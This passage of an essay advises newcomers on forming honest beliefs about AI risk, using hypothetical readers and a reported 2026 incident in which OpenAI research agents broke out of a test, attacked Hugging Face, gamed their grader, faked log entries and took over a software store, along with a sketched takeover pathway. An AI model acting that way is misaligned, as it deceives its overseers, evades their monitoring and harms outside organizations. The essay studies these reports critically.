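A newcomer also doesn't have to go all the way from doubt to belief. She can raise her credence from 0.02 to 0.05, say so, and go no further than her evidence supports. But using numbers won't protect her from drift. If her credence rises by a percentage point a month because of the company she keeps, each change will seem too small to need an explanation.

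### Three newcomers

Hannah, a computer science student, joins a reading group because she wants to understand why some researchers expect a catastrophe. She can succeed without being convinced, just as a historian can understand why people believed in witches. Nanda's favourite technique, which would suit her, is to restate a researcher's argument in his own words and ask what he has missed. He quickly finds out where he is confused or merely deferring to the researcher. He also asks researchers where they most disagree with one another.

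Hannah is inquiring, even if she ends up agreeing with the group. But she could mistake being fluent in the group's arguments for having judged them well. After ten weeks she may be able to explain six arguments for the danger and one against it, and the six may seem stronger partly because she has rehearsed them. Before she judges the conclusion, she should be able to state the critics' case well enough to satisfy a critic.

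Owen is bored with his job in insurance. He has met people who work on AI safety and envies their sense of purpose, so he applies for a fellowship in the hope that it will convince him. He is much closer to Pascal's reader, and has less excuse. Pascal thought that reason could not settle whether God exists, but Owen could examine the evidence and has picked an answer first. He is persuading himself if he reads only what the fellowship gives him and pushes his doubts aside.

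Like Nick at Harvard, Owen may still come across good evidence, and his eventual belief could be rational. But he wants purpose, and he is treating belief as the way to get it. He could do useful work on the security of AI systems while thinking a catastrophe unlikely, or volunteer at a hospice. Once his happiness no longer depended on the answer, he could look into AI risk much as Hannah does.

Ruth thinks AI risk is overblown. In June 2026, before her first meeting, she writes down a credence of 0.2 that AI agents will increasingly evade the limits people set as they become more capable. She thinks the chance that some company's agents will break out of a test and attack another organization by the end of the year is 0.3 if that claim is true and 0.1 if it is false.

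A month later, agents attack Hugging Face. By her own figures, Ruth's credence should rise to 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.08), or about 0.43. If the year had passed without such an attack, it should have fallen to about 0.16. Her notes make it harder for her to dismiss the attack, and harder for an excited group to persuade her to raise her credence to 0.9 or to believe she has learned the chance of human extinction, which is a different claim.

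The notes should also distinguish what the agents were able to do from what they chose to do. Barry (2026) argues in *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* that expert assessments and tests of hacking skill had already led people to expect that leading models could carry out such an attack. If Ruth expected that too, the agents' skill should hardly affect her credence. She can learn more from their choice to attack a company nobody had asked them to attack.

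The blogger thezvi (2026), in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, calls the affair "exactly what has been predicted." To check whether that is true, one can find predictions that people wrote down beforehand and see how likely they said such an attack was. Ruth can do this with her own predictions. She could still cheat by making her forecasts so extreme that only a disaster would count against her.

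### Staying outside

Owen's old colleagues may tell him that he worries about AI only because he joined a fellowship. Garber's contingency objection applies to them too. If Owen had joined a software company instead, he might have spent the year hearing managers joke about AI catastrophe, reading the articles his colleagues shared and earning a salary that depended on selling AI.

Someone who doesn't join a community still absorbs a view from friends and newspapers. Nanda says that most of the world thinks AI safety is nonsense, and that newcomers should take this seriously before they stake a career on it. Newcomers should, but most people who dismiss AI safety have spent very little time on the question and have picked up their opinion from one another. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than their numbers suggest, as it is in a small group whose members adopt each other's views.

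People's interpretations of the Hugging Face attack depended largely on their existing views. The Next Web's *The AI that hacked Hugging Face keeps looking less like a mastermind* calls it a Rorschach test. In July, before the detailed reports appeared, Hindustan Times' *‘Primarily a PR story’* quoted the computer scientist John Thickstun, who saw it as part of a long campaign by OpenAI to make its products seem powerful by calling them dangerous. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* describes later revelations about OpenAI's models as "the stuff of sci-fi." Someone whose friends all agreed with Thickstun might have stopped reading in July and missed the best evidence. A fellow who reads only the fellowship's list would also miss it.

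Many critics fit neither camp, and a newcomer who learns to sort people into believers and deniers will have trouble understanding them. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer quoted in AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test*, blames the company for neglecting basic engineering and says that talk of autonomous machines lets it escape responsibility. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, similarly criticise investigations that focus on the agents' behaviour and overlook managers' decisions. Marcus, in *OpenAI’s disconcerting hack of HuggingFace*, accuses AI companies of enjoying "the doom card" but still thinks the attack should be a wake-up call.

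Both sides can raise the contingency objection, so it can't settle their argument. Each side can still use Vavova's principle to look for specific reasons to suspect that it is mistaken. Owen wanted to be convinced, and his imagined colleagues' bonuses depend on AI sales. Once they noticed these reasons, they would all have to go back to the evidence.

### What anyone can check from home

With a new model, AI companies often publish a *system card* describing what it can do and how it performed in safety tests. The company chooses the tests and how to describe the results. Cards for released products may also contain little about models the public never sees, and an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release carried out most of the attack on Hugging Face.

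The public record of the attack itself is much fuller. On 26 August, OpenAI published a 37-page technical report, and the research organizations METR and Redwood Research published a 91-page analysis, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). A patient reader with no connection to the field can learn a great deal from both.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how about 1,200 agents left one another more than 70,000 messages and files in a shared software store. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. Many of the tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI reports that no model had solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93 percent of the tasks agents discussed on the message board were among those 198.

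The accounts also differ in places. OpenAI writes that the agents were trying to cheat by finding solutions online. METR found that within hours they had worked out how to generate the correct answer to any task, but expected the grader to reject answers obtained that way. The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about the grader. OpenAI also says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors see, whereas METR found faked entries in at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts it reviewed. Both statements could be true if they concern different logs, but someone reading at home can't tell whether they do.

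These documents contain evidence for Khlaaf's view as well as Cotra's. OpenAI discloses that on 27 June its staff traced suspicious network activity to the same kind of test and let the test continue. On 5 July they found that agents had taken control of the software store. They made some repairs, resumed testing on 7 July, and did not detect the suspicious activity that led them to discover the attack until 19 July. iTnews' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack mixed technical brilliance with incoherent noise* summarizes a post-mortem with input from nearly 700 corporate security chiefs. The post-mortem found that the agents kept repeating steps that had already worked and filled logs with gibberish. It called fears of an all-powerful hacker somewhat overblown for now, but warned that future attacks might be better.

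Some of what readers would most like to know is not public. OpenAI set the dates METR could examine and could remove confidential material from its report. The agreed scope left out how training produced the behaviour and whether the agents would have done something worse. The investigators could not run the main model. They had so many records that they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved in the attack, to analyse them, and could not rule out that it had misled them. They acknowledge that worry about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in affected some judgment calls in the drafting, though they stand by their conclusions.

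People within the AI risk community have criticized these limits. On the forum LessWrong, a commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* asked for the kind of access and editorial independence that American air-crash investigators have. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR itself wants outside experts to be able to run the models and study their training data. Joining a reading group would give a newcomer none of this, because OpenAI keeps its records from members too. The group could only help her understand the public evidence.

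Readers of the reports must also make the largest inference themselves. Cotra, giving her own opinion and not METR's, writes that the attack feels more than halfway to a full AI takeover. In her account of how the rest might happen, agents would set up a hidden operation inside an AI company, newer models would join it, the company would hand over more and more of its work, and governments would come to depend on the results. If someone gives each of these four steps a 0.7 chance, assuming the earlier ones have happened, the whole sequence has a chance of about 0.24, compared with about 0.008 if each step gets 0.3. Two people could therefore agree about everything that happened in July and still differ thirtyfold on the chance of this sequence, before considering other ways AI might cause a catastrophe.

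### Safeguards

Before her first meeting, a newcomer can write down how likely she thinks it is that AI will cause a catastrophe by a certain date, and why. She can also record her credences in several narrower claims that the next year will test. Without this record, she may later misremember how doubtful she was. Her standards may also change, and she can look back at her reasons to see what would have impressed her before she joined.

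She should also name what would raise her credence and what would lower it. If she can think only of things that would raise it, she will treat every piece of news as confirming the danger. For example, she might decide to lower her credence if companies gave agents much more freedom for two years and outside investigators found fewer break-outs.

Nanda recommends setting a timer for an hour, writing out the case for AI safety as the most important problem to work on, and then attacking it. This is useful, but it starts from one side. A newcomer could spend a second hour writing the case that the danger is small, and attack that too.

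A newcomer should spend as much time on critics as on advocates, so that she checks the arguments she likes as closely as the ones she doesn't, and a critic should choose the critical readings. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) asked people in the field what big mistakes their community had made. That is a good question for her to ask too, both of current members and of people who have left. She doesn't have to give both sides equal credence, since she may well find one side's arguments much better.

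She will have to take some things on trust. The slides *Forming Inside Views on AI Safety (Without Stress!)* call a completely independent view "ludicrous", because even predicting when advanced AI will arrive requires some knowledge of economics, politics and computer hardware. Nanda suggests asking whether experts would know if they were wrong. He is more willing to disagree with moral philosophers than with mathematicians, because mathematicians find out whether their proofs work.

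By this test, a newcomer should defer much more readily to safety researchers about how models behave than about extinction, on which nobody has a track record. The test also casts doubt on Nanda's suggestion that one can do well by averaging the beliefs of the smart people who have thought about a problem longest. People who found AI risk unconvincing mostly stopped thinking about it, so the average would leave many of them out. Nanda does distinguish between what he concludes on his own and what he believes after taking other people's views into account. If a newcomer does the same and tells others which is which, Bob and Charlie won't count her view as independent when she is only repeating Alice's.

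She should put off commitments that are hard to reverse, such as moving to another city or giving up a career, until she has examined the main objections, because such commitments would make those objections harder to accept. But waiting could also do harm. Cotra thinks that agents will probably be able to set up a hidden operation inside an AI company within six months, and a person who finds that plausible will not want to reflect for a year. She does not have to be convinced of a danger to help guard against it, so in the meantime she can take work that is easy to leave.

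After some months she should take a break from the meetings and group chats and estimate her credence again. If it has dropped, being around the group may have been keeping it high. She might also have forgotten the arguments, so she should reread them, along with the best replies, before she settles on a number. It would help to do this with a friend who never joined and won't mind what she concludes.
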